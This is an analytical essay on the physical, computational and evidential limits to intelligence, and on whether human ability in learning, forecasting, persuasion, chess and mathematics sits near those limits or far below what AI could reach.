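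How close the brain is to the physical limits on energy efficiency affects how much better hardware could get after machines match it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, put the brain about a million times short of the limit. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the practical limits, so machines as efficient as a brain would have little left to gain. He reasons that reliable switches need more than the bare minimum of energy and that sending signals along wires uses energy too. A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes the calculation. In the discussion of that reply, Cannell says his claim covers only conventional computers, which erase bits as they work. In principle, a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps that erase nothing, and Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase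 a bit, does not apply to those steps. Such machines may never be practical.

Even if Cannell is right, the limit applies to computing per joule, and machines can use more joules. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* notes that a bird flies a long way on few calories, but a plane gets from New York to London much sooner because it burns a lot of cheap fuel. A machine may also need fewer steps than a brain for the same task. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds.

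Conventional chips have an energy-efficiency limit that they could reach within decades. A modern chip uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules each time it switches (*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023), a few thousand times Landauer's minimum. If the energy per operation kept halving every 1.57 years, a historical trend that Sandberg cites, chips would reach the minimum in about 18 years. After that, more computing would require more power, colder machines or reversible computing. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses Landauer's minimum and a data centre's power supply to cap how fast an AI there could improve. Such a cap can rule out infinite growth in a finite time but still allows steady growth to a very high level.

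### Speed, memory and distance

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run, even if it erases nothing. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it, and the time is shorter when the system has more energy. Lloyd uses this to show that a computer with energy *E* can perform at most

2*E*/π*ħ*

operations per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², one kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors does not raise the total, because each gets less energy and runs more slowly. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier proposed a limit of *mc*²/*h*, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram. This is exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure, though critics said that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty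 principle.

For comparison, Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain (*New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*). Lloyd's limit is more than 10³⁵ times as high. No engineer knows how to approach it, because it includes all the energy in the computer's atoms, and Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone ever will. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers the limit to about 10⁴⁷, and to 10³⁹ for a more realistic computer that stores its bits in atomic nuclei. The lower figure is still 10²⁴ times Carlsmith's.

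The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. In the notation of Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, a sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2)

bits. A brain of 1.4 kilograms would fit in a sphere with a radius of about 6.7 centimetres, so the bound is about 2.4 × 10⁴² bits. The brain has up to 10¹⁵ synapses, so even if each of them stored ten bits, it would hold only 10¹⁶.

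The speed of light is a tighter constraint. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels three million times as fast and covers 450 kilometres in that time. A computer 450 kilometres wide could therefore send signals from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does. But if it ran a million times as fast as a brain, it would have to shrink to 45 centimetres for signals to cross it in the same number of processing steps. A mind as wide as Earth's orbit would need more than 16 minutes to send a signal across itself, so its parts would have to do most of their thinking separately, like the members of a large organisation.

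### What limits a brain

Brains meet other limits long before these. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), the journalist Douglas Fox writes that energy is part of the reason evolution does not simply give animals more neurons or faster ones. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, and communication accounts for 80% of the energy used in the cortex.

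Wiring is another limit. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that are further apart, so signals have further to travel. Thicker fibres are faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40% to its speed. Thicker fibres also take up space and push apart the regions they connect. Large brains reduce these problems by having fewer long-distance connections and more specialised areas. Primates have partly avoided them, because neurons in larger primate brains are hardly bigger than those in smaller ones. A human brain fits about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent with that many would need a brain of 45 kilograms.

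Even if smaller neurons are better, noise limits how far evolution can shrink them. Neurons produce signals with protein valves called ion channels, which heat can open at random. A thick fibre has enough channels for these random openings to average out, but in a thin one a single channel can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that fibres become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already produce about six false signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

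Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead. Gerhard Roth, another neuroscientist, points out that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. This suggests that evolution may have little room left to improve those circuits.

This is good evidence that brains face steep trade-offs, and perhaps that they are near the kind of local peak Chalmers describes. It is much weaker evidence about machines, because engineers can start again with new components, whereas evolution has to modify the parts it already has. Computers also aren't limited by the size of the birth canal or to the roughly 400 calories a day that a brain uses.

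### When more computing adds little

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. To look *d* moves ahead, counting the moves of both players, a program that checks everything must examine about 35 to the power of *d* positions. A million times more computing therefore adds

log 1,000,000 / log 35 ≈ 3.9

moves, or about two for each player. Suppose that a program examines one position per operation. The last row below uses an estimate by Lloyd, reported in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015), that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far.

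| Computer | Operations | Moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's figure for the brain, for one second | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| One kilogram with bits in atomic nuclei, for one second | 10³⁹ | 25 |
| Lloyd's limit for one kilogram, for one second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 33 |
| The universe, for its whole history | 10¹²⁰ | 78 |

A game with 40 moves per side lasts 80 moves, so even a computer made from the whole universe could not search it to the end.

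Chess programs beat people because they avoid most of this work. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the others. At best, this reduces the number of positions to examine to about its square root, so a million times more computing lets the program look about eight moves further ahead instead of four. If good judgement leaves only three moves worth considering in each position, the same increase adds more than twelve. Extra computing therefore helps more when the search method is better. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

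Prediction has a similar problem, and better algorithms don't always solve it. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Sandberg gives the standard formula, in which an initial error *e* grows to *e* × exp(λ*t*) after time *t*. If a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *M*, it lasts for

*t* = (1/λ) ln(*M*/*e*).

Measuring a chaotic system ten times more accurately extends the forecast by the same amount of time however accurate the measurements already were. That time is (ln 10)/λ, where λ is the exponential growth rate of errors. If errors double every day, a tenfold improvement adds 3.3 days and a millionfold improvement adds 20. An agent with a perfect model of the system and unlimited computing power would still have to make those measurements.

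But a limit on forecasting a system is not always a limit on achieving goals in it. A more intelligent agent could choose better measurements, predict averages instead of details, or make plans that work in any weather.

### Hard problems and impossible ones

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one seems to take much longer. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

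Satisfiability, one of the hardest problems in NP, is the problem of finding a set of yes-or-no answers that meets a list of conditions. With *n* questions, there are 2 to the power of *n* possible sets. If computers double in speed every year, trying every set can handle only one more question each year. With 400 questions, it could need more operations than Lloyd's limit for the whole history of the universe.

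The AI researcher Toby Walsh uses this kind of example to argue against runaway growth in intelligence. He writes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that even exponential improvements "are no match for computational complexity". Genewein and colleagues reply that these limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computing. Satisfiability programs regularly solve practical problems with many thousands of questions, because those problems have patterns the programs can use. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also hard, but for cities on a flat map, efficient methods can guarantee a route within 1% of the shortest.

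Walsh accepts that much of AI relies on shortcuts, but correctly adds that shortcuts have limits too. For example, in satisfiability problems where each condition can be met in three ways, a random set of answers meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, even when some set of answers meets every condition. The argument that AI can avoid computational limits by approximating therefore holds for some tasks but not others, and someone has to check whether it holds for a given task.

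Some of these limits are conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that any algorithm for satisfiability takes exponentially growing time in the worst cases. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. If the hypothesis is false, faster algorithms exist even for the worst cases, although P and NP might still be different.

For other problems, such as Turing's problem of telling which programs run forever, no general method can exist, however fast the computer. This does little to limit superintelligence relative to people, who face the same barrier unless human thought does something that no computer can. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh that a superintelligence does not have to solve such problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Yampolskiy also suggests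 that quantum computers could avoid most of the limits from complexity. This is too hopeful, because nobody has found a quantum algorithm that efficiently solves the hardest problems in NP, and quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems such as Turing's.

### Waiting for experiments

Reasoning cannot supply every fact. If nobody can simulate an organism or an economy accurately enough, the only way to find out how it will respond is to try something and wait. Genewein and colleagues list this as a limit on superintelligence, along with the time and energy it takes to build things. A system that thought a million times as fast as a person could do five million years of thinking during a five-year drug trial. It might use the time to design better trials, run many at once or look for early signs of success. But the trial would still take five years if its purpose was to find out whether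 a treatment works for that long and no earlier sign could reveal the answer.

This makes the tenfold speed advantage in the DeepMind definition harder to achieve than it looks. Suppose a project takes the experts ten years, five of which they spend on a trial that nobody can shorten. A machine that did everything else instantly would be only twice as fast. The definition covers "virtually all" tasks, which allows some exceptions, but medicine and social policy may contain many such projects.

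None of these limits shows whether a particular feat is possible. Genewein and colleagues give the examples of curing ageing and simulating a full human brain.

### Why growth might stop below the highest ceiling

The limits so far apply at different levels, and AI may stop improving at a low one long before it gets near a high one. Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling:

| Kind of ceiling | Where it comes from | What could raise it |
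|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner lacks some facts and can lose an unfair game | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The best possible design still has only so much matter and energy | More matter and energy |
| Hardware paradigm | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | A different kind of computer |
| Algorithmic paradigm | The best neural network may make poor use of its computing power | A different kind of AI |
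| Training data | The data contain too little about some skills | New data, including from experiments |
| Earlier stall | The AI that began the process has some weakness | A different starting system |

Once a system had used the resources around one star, the second ceiling would take a very long time to raise. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but the volume a civilisation can reach by expanding at a fixed speed grows only with the cube of time, so each eightfold increase in volume takes twice as long as the one before.

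Training data could limit AI much sooner. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, though simulations and AI-generated data might replace it. Ord adds that text leaves out a lot of what people know, especially skills that are hard to put into words. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and progress may level off on tasks where it can't.

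Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might end well below the highest ceiling, though people who discuss explosions sometimes assume that it would end only there and produce something all-knowing or perfectly rational. A system may become harder to improve as it gets larger and more complicated, and this could stop its growth before it reaches an optimal design. Two explosions that began with different systems could therefore end at different levels. A system stuck under the algorithmic ceiling also might not be intelligent enough to invent the next paradigm, even if that paradigm would work on the same chips.

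Even a low ceiling set by one of these limits could be far above human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits to growth in computing to determine where it levels off.

### Whether the limits are near or far

Walsh's paper makes a "limits of intelligence" argument as well as the one about complexity. The argument starts from known physical limits, such as the speed of light, and adds that complex systems may have limits of their own. Walsh's example is Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships per person, derived from the link between brain size and social group size in primates. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to it, but also little reason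 to think that it must be far above us. In 2016, Walsh expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially.

Yampolskiy agrees that limits exist and that performance on some tasks has already reached them. For example, researchers have worked out perfect play for checkers and tic-tac-toe. But Yampolskiy replies that the limits on intelligence in general may be too far away to affect an intelligence explosion. Less convincingly, Yampolskiy also speculates that physical constants might change faster than intelligence improves.

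Walsh is right that a limit could be near or far, but estimates for computing put it enormously far away. Dunbar's number also supports Walsh's argument less than it needs to, because if group size depends on brain size, the limit rises with brain size, and nobody has to build a machine as small as a brain. Walsh's doubt about ability is stronger, since the chess and weather examples show that huge increases in computing or accuracy can bring small gains.

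The two also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh uses the same halving pattern as Chalmers's example to argue that a system could improve forever and still stay below a fixed level. Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose steps keep shrinking while the total grows without limit, so diminishing returns need not create a ceiling. But the total takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10⁴³ to pass 100. At one improvement per second, a system would need far longer than the age of the universe to reach 100.

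## How close human ability is to the limits

Physics allows far more computing than a brain can do, but people might still be close to the best possible performance at many tasks they care about. The AI researcher François Chollet argues this about learning, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue it about forecasting and persuasion. Their critics reply that the human level is just where evolution happened to leave us, and that there is no reason to think it is the limit.

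### Learning from little experience

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. In a simplified form, it is

intelligence = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

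On this measure, a chess program that needs millions of games to reach a certain level is less intelligent than a person who reaches it in a few thousand, if both started with the same knowledge.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a later post in which Chollet uses this definition to argue against open-ended growth in intelligence. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal. On Towell's reading, Chollet thinks human intelligence is already close to that point.

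A ratio like this does have a maximum, but people could be close to it or nowhere near it. For example, in a game where a player has to find a secret number between 1 and 1,000,000 by asking yes-or-no questions, the best strategy is to halve the remaining range each time, which takes at most 20 questions. A person who knows this strategy is at the limit, and no superintelligence could do better on average. Someone who tries the numbers in order faces the same limit but needs about 500,000 questions on average, about 25,000 times as many.

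Towell accepts that humans learn impressively from small amounts of data, and mentions their scores of about 85% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new case. For years AI systems did much worse than people, but they have since passed that score and done well on later versions of the test. Driving is another good example for Chollet. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. These comparisons show that people learn efficiently compared with the machines of the time, but not how close people are to the best possible learner. Teenagers also have years of experience of seeing and moving, which Chollet's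 formula counts against them.

AI Futures Project adds that people differ from one another in data efficiency by orders of magnitude. If that is right, most people cannot be close to the optimum. For example, if one person needs a tenth of the experience that another needs to learn the same thing, the slower learner is at most a tenth as efficient as the best possible learner. Chollet could answer that the faster person started with more relevant knowledge, which would make the real difference in efficiency smaller. Nobody has measured prior knowledge well enough to settle this.

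Chollet also argues that humans can get most of machines' advantages in processing speed, working memory and recall from tools such as notebooks and databases. Towell replies that a notebook adds storage, but its owner can still think about only seven or so items at once. If a problem depends on how 500 quantities interact, there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to pick seven of them. At one group per second, it would take 47 million years to consider them all, and some patterns might appear only in larger groups.

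A sensible person would instead write a program to look for the pattern. But then the program does the part of the thinking that the person could not do, so the example no longer shows that human intelligence is near the limit. Towell's example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists had spent decades on this problem with supercomputers and a good understanding of the chemistry. According to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before AlphaFold raised it to about 90%.

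Evolution shaped human learning for tracking other people, using tools and navigating, so people may be close to the optimum on problems like those and far from it on others. Towell makes a stronger claim, that the no-free-lunch theorem, which gives every possible problem equal weight, guarantees that humans are poor at problems evolution did not prepare them for. That goes too far. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also question whether humans are truly general, and argue that AI should specialise instead of copying the human range of abilities.

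### Forecasting and irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can outperform people by as much as it does at chess. They argue that on many others, people are already close to the limit, because most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves and can't be reduced.

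They back this up with two predictions, which AI Futures Project quotes. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If an event has a true probability *p*, no forecaster can expect a score below

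*p*(1 − *p*).

The best expected score for a fair coin is therefore 0.25, and for an event with a 90% chance it is 0.09.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares this baseline with the professional forecasters, or "Pros", at the forecasting website Metaculus. They beat a person who always says 50% by about 0.13, so their score is about 0.12. If the evidence available beforehand justified 86% confidence in one outcome on every question, the limit would be about 0.12, and the Pros would have reached it. If the evidence justified 95% confidence on every question, the limit would be just under 0.05, and more than half of the Pros' error would be avoidable.

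Nobody can check directly which of these is closer to the truth, because each event happens only once. Another Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that we can only compare forecasters with one another. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that some forecasting error will always remain because the same present could lead to several futures. That is a good reason to believe that a limit exists, but not that it lies at the human level.

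Metaculus regularly compares a team of its Pro forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question against the Pros. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | AI team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
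| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. The choice of AI systems mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

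ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows similar results. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, which are often about one-off events and require judgement. On questions generated automatically from economic and other data, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The main weakness is that the human forecasts date from 2024, so comparisons involving newer questions rely on statistical extrapolation.

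de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because they seemed bad at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. Their solutions to important open problems in mathematics removed that doubt. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the results point the same way. AI systems held five of the top ten places in a summer 2026 Metaculus tournament that was open to the public.

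Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. It is less clear how well they do on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by its own superforecasters, disputes the stronger claims. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company points out that the Metaculus Pros are not its Superforecasters and says that no AI company has accepted its invitation to a proper contest. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but it is right that a direct contest would be better evidence than an extrapolation from 2024.

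Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans has therefore survived so far, since AI can match them without contradicting it. But the results don't yet support their explanation, because a system that improves quickly will be level with people for a while whether it is about to overtake them or about to stop improving. The evidence for a limit near the human level would be much stronger if the AI team's score stayed close to zero for several more years while AI improved at everything else.

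There is also a way to look for avoidable error without knowing the true probabilities. Suppose that the Pros give an event a probability *p* and the AI team gives it *q*. The Brier score of their average forecast is always lower than the average of their two scores by

(*p* − *q*)²/4.

If two forecasting teams are equally accurate but regularly disagree, neither has reached the limit, because averaging their forecasts would beat both. When one team says 60% and the other says 80%, the averaged forecast has a squared error 0.01 lower than the mean of the two teams' squared errors. Two teams at the limit with the same information would have to give the same probabilities.

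Agreement would be harder to interpret, because AI systems can read human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It also describes a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. A system that mostly copies the market will be close to human accuracy even if the real limit is much higher.

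### How much better forecasts could get

The case for a nearby limit comes partly from a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-authored on predicting sports results and film revenues. The errors of prediction markets were only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. Perhaps the simple models had already captured almost everything that anyone could predict.

Astral Codex Ten answers that sport is a bad guide to the limits of forecasting, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to make teams more equal and keep results uncertain. Few people would watch a sport in which the taller team always won. Sports markets beat a guess of 50% by only about 0.04 on the Brier score. The Metaculus Pros have beaten it by about three times as much on mostly geopolitical questions, so a limit estimated from sport would already be too low.

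Alexander then estimates how good a forecaster could get, using a scale on which an average person scores about 0, the best AI systems 30, the Pros 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. The last column of the table shows the average probability each forecaster would give to an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%.

| Assumption about the best possible AI | Score | Forecast |
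|---|---|---|
| It beats the best humans by as much as prediction markets beat simple models | 56 | 54% |
| It beats the best human team by as much as that team beats ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| It is as far above the best humans as the best chess programs are | 85 | 62% |

These are rough analogies, and Alexander admits that some of the numbers are guesses, but the table shows what moderate headroom would look like. Even in the last row, the AI is far from an oracle, though it would be better informed than any person or market. Alexander expects the same skill to help it spot risks nobody has thought to ask about. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will pull well ahead of top humans instead of levelling off near them.

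AI Futures Project makes a historical argument for the same conclusion. In 1980, an observer might have taken professional pundits as the limit of human forecasting. Philip Tetlock's research later identified superforecasters who did better, and methods that combined many people's forecasts then did better still. Each apparent limit was only the best performance so far. This is a good reason not to assume that the current record is the limit, but we would also see a series of improvements on the way to a real limit, as long as they kept getting smaller.

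### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is further from what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* says their prediction is already failing, and cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, debated people one to one. When it had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time. But the human debaters were ordinary participants, not trained persuaders, and the experiment tested whether people changed their minds about a debate topic, not whether they acted against their own interests.

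The essay also mentions people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These cases involve terrible harm, but without a comparison group they cannot show whether AI is better than a skilled human manipulator at getting people to harm themselves. No ethical experiment could test that directly. Researchers could test milder versions, such as whether AI is better than professional salespeople at getting people to give up small amounts of money for no good reason.

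It's also unclear what irreducible error would mean for persuasion. Missing information about the future limits forecasting, but the limit on persuasion comes from listeners, who may refuse to change their minds whatever anyone says. AI Futures Project points out that someone who had only met the people in one village could not have predicted how charismatic Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan would be. This suggests that the best persuader in a small group is far from the limit, but it doesn't show how many people a better one would persuade.

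### Whether human text confines AI to human ideas

Another argument for a limit near the human level applies only to AI that learns from people. A language model learns to predict human text, so it learns the distinctions that people make. If a better theory needs a concept that nobody has thought of, training on that text may not lead the model to form it. Some researchers call this possible obstacle the abstraction barrier.

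A model that learns from text is not necessarily limited to what the writers understood, because text contains people's observations as well as their ideas. For example, until the eighteenth century few people clearly distinguished heat from temperature, and a model trained only on earlier writing would probably have mixed them up too. But that writing could still have contained evidence for the distinction, such as the observation that ice takes a long time to melt without getting warmer. A good enough learner might have noticed that one concept could not explain such reports.

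AI can also learn without human examples. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, with little more than the rules and enough computing power. Because it had no human games to imitate, it was not limited by human ideas about chess. They argue that this approach does not carry over to science and social science, where new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations. Societies will not let AI developers run such experiments as fast as they like, which limits how quickly AI can learn in these fields.

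AI Futures Project replies that some people learn a lot about society just by reading history and talking to others, and that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day. This is a good answer to the claim that AI has no new data, but a weaker one to the claim about experiments. Conversations can show what people believe and want, but they are a poor way to find out what would happen if, for example, a government doubled a tax.

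New mathematical proofs are probably the best evidence that models trained on human text can go beyond it, because they show that AI can discover facts no person knew. But most of these proofs answer questions people had already asked, in terms people had already defined, so they are weaker evidence that AI can invent the concepts a new science would need. A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before a great discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. The result would still be hard to interpret, since a failure might only mean that too little old text survives to train a good model, and a success might mean that the old text already came close to stating the idea.

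*AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that the barrier might not matter much even if it existed. If AI could be only as intelligent as the best human, a developer could still run a million copies of an AI mathematician as good as John von Neumann, each working at machine speed. The group would far outperform any existing university, though through speed and numbers rather than better kinds of thought.

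### Why evolution might have stopped well short

One argument that intelligence could go far beyond the human level is that the brain's size and energy supply are tightly limited. Evolution also had no reason to make people as good as possible at most of the things we now test, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the limit. AI Futures Project points out, for example, that nothing on the African savanna rewarded people for getting the best possible Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy.

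The argument is strong for recent skills, such as higher mathematics, and weaker for old ones. Animals have been seeing, moving and finding their way for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had much longer to bring those skills close to the limit. That fits the history of AI, in which programs passed people at chess long before robots could handle objects as well as a child.

According to a related argument, humans may be close to the least intelligent species that could build a civilisation. Human intelligence rose slowly over millions of years. Once people were able to build cities and write things down, they did so within a few thousand years, which is too short a time for evolution to make them much more intelligent. So civilisation began almost as soon as a species was able to start one. On this view, the fact that humans are the most intelligent animals on Earth doesn't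 show whether more intelligent minds could come later.

The timing does not fit perfectly, because people with brains much like ours lived for over 200,000 years before they began to farm. Besides intelligence, they may have needed a stable climate, larger populations or more knowledge from earlier generations. In that case, humans might have been well above the minimum when civilisation started. Even if we are at the minimum, the argument doesn't show how far above it the maximum is. It mainly removes a reason to think that humans are special, since any species that built the first civilisation would seem impressive to itself.

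The range of human ability can also mislead. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky 2008) argues that people picture intelligence as a scale from the "village idiot" to Einstein because the minds they meet fall in that range. Among all possible designs for a brain, these two are almost identical, with the same parts in the same arrangement. The designs are that similar, but a small difference in design can make a large difference in ability, as it evidently did for Einstein. The argument therefore works better as a warning against treating Einstein as the natural end of the scale than as evidence that people differ little in ability.

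The level of the best human also depends on how many humans there are. AI Futures Project notes that the most talented person in a village will lose to the most talented person in a city, who will lose to the best in the world. If an ability follows a bell curve, we can work out how far above average the best person should be:

| Population | Expected level of the best person, in standard deviations above the average |
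|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 |

This calculation involves no ceiling. A world record might stand at 6.4 standard deviations above the mean simply because 8 billion people are alive, and a larger population would probably beat it. If a ceiling lay just above the best humans, we might expect many top performers to bunch just below it, as top students do on an exam that is too easy.

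### Where machines have gone far ahead

Chess gives the clearest measurement over time of how much room there is above human ability. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. Before the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played IBM's Deep Blue in 1996, Levy predicted that Kasparov would win all six games. Kasparov won by only 4–2, and lost the rematch a year later. For some years afterwards, a human working with a program could still beat the program alone. By about 2013, according to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, the human no longer improved the program's play.

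Once a chess program wins almost every game, its results stop showing how much it is improving. A player at 99% of perfection would lose regularly to one at 99.9%. Handicaps make the size of the gap measurable. Astral Codex Ten says that when computers first overtook the champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to make them lose again. The best programs can now give top players a handicap worth about 2.4 pawns. For comparison, a three-pawn handicap is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

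The best humans were therefore a long way from perfect play, although for most of the twentieth century nobody could have measured how far. Programs may now be approaching that limit. They have taken somewhat longer to gain the third pawn than the first two, and a rough guess from Fable, an Anthropic model that Alexander consulted, is that perfect play would be worth three to five pawns.

Mathematics has no such score, but open problems provide a rough test because people have already tried and failed to solve them. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement has many more such pairs than a suitable square grid. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Genewein and colleagues list several more results, besides the one on the flow of fluids. One is a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis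 conjecture, which would limit how much faster quantum computers can solve problems that have no special structure. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Another is a single batch of AI work that produced hundreds of mathematical papers, many of which also include proofs in Lean.

These results show that mathematicians were not close to the limit of what anyone could prove from existing knowledge, but the reason is less clear. Some of the problems may have needed an idea that people would never have had, while others may just have needed more patience than anyone could spare. The second explanation would still leave room to improve on human ability, but through speed and numbers rather than quality. The results also reflect a selection effect, since AI has solved the problems within its reach, and those that remain could be only slightly harder or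 hopeless.

Software gives similar evidence. Genewein and colleagues report that AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read. Each flaw could give a user more control over a computer than they should have. Programmers had been checking this code for more than thirty years, so people were not near the limit at finding such flaws.

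Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still say that most tasks are not like chess. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sorts tasks by what limits human performance. In chess, people cannot calculate enough. In medical research, they lack knowledge that only further study can provide. In writing, the limit is inherent in the task. AI can far outperform people only when calculation is the limit, and Narayanan thinks such tasks are the exception.

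The categories are helpful, but the first includes more tasks than it seems to. Protein folding seemed to require biological knowledge we lacked until AlphaFold showed that existing data contained most of the answer. Searching for a proof requires no experiments, and the Linux flaws were visible in public code. In these tasks, as in chess, the available information already determines the answer, but people struggle to find it because there are too many possibilities to search or too many facts to combine. We should expect the most room to improve on human ability in tasks like these.

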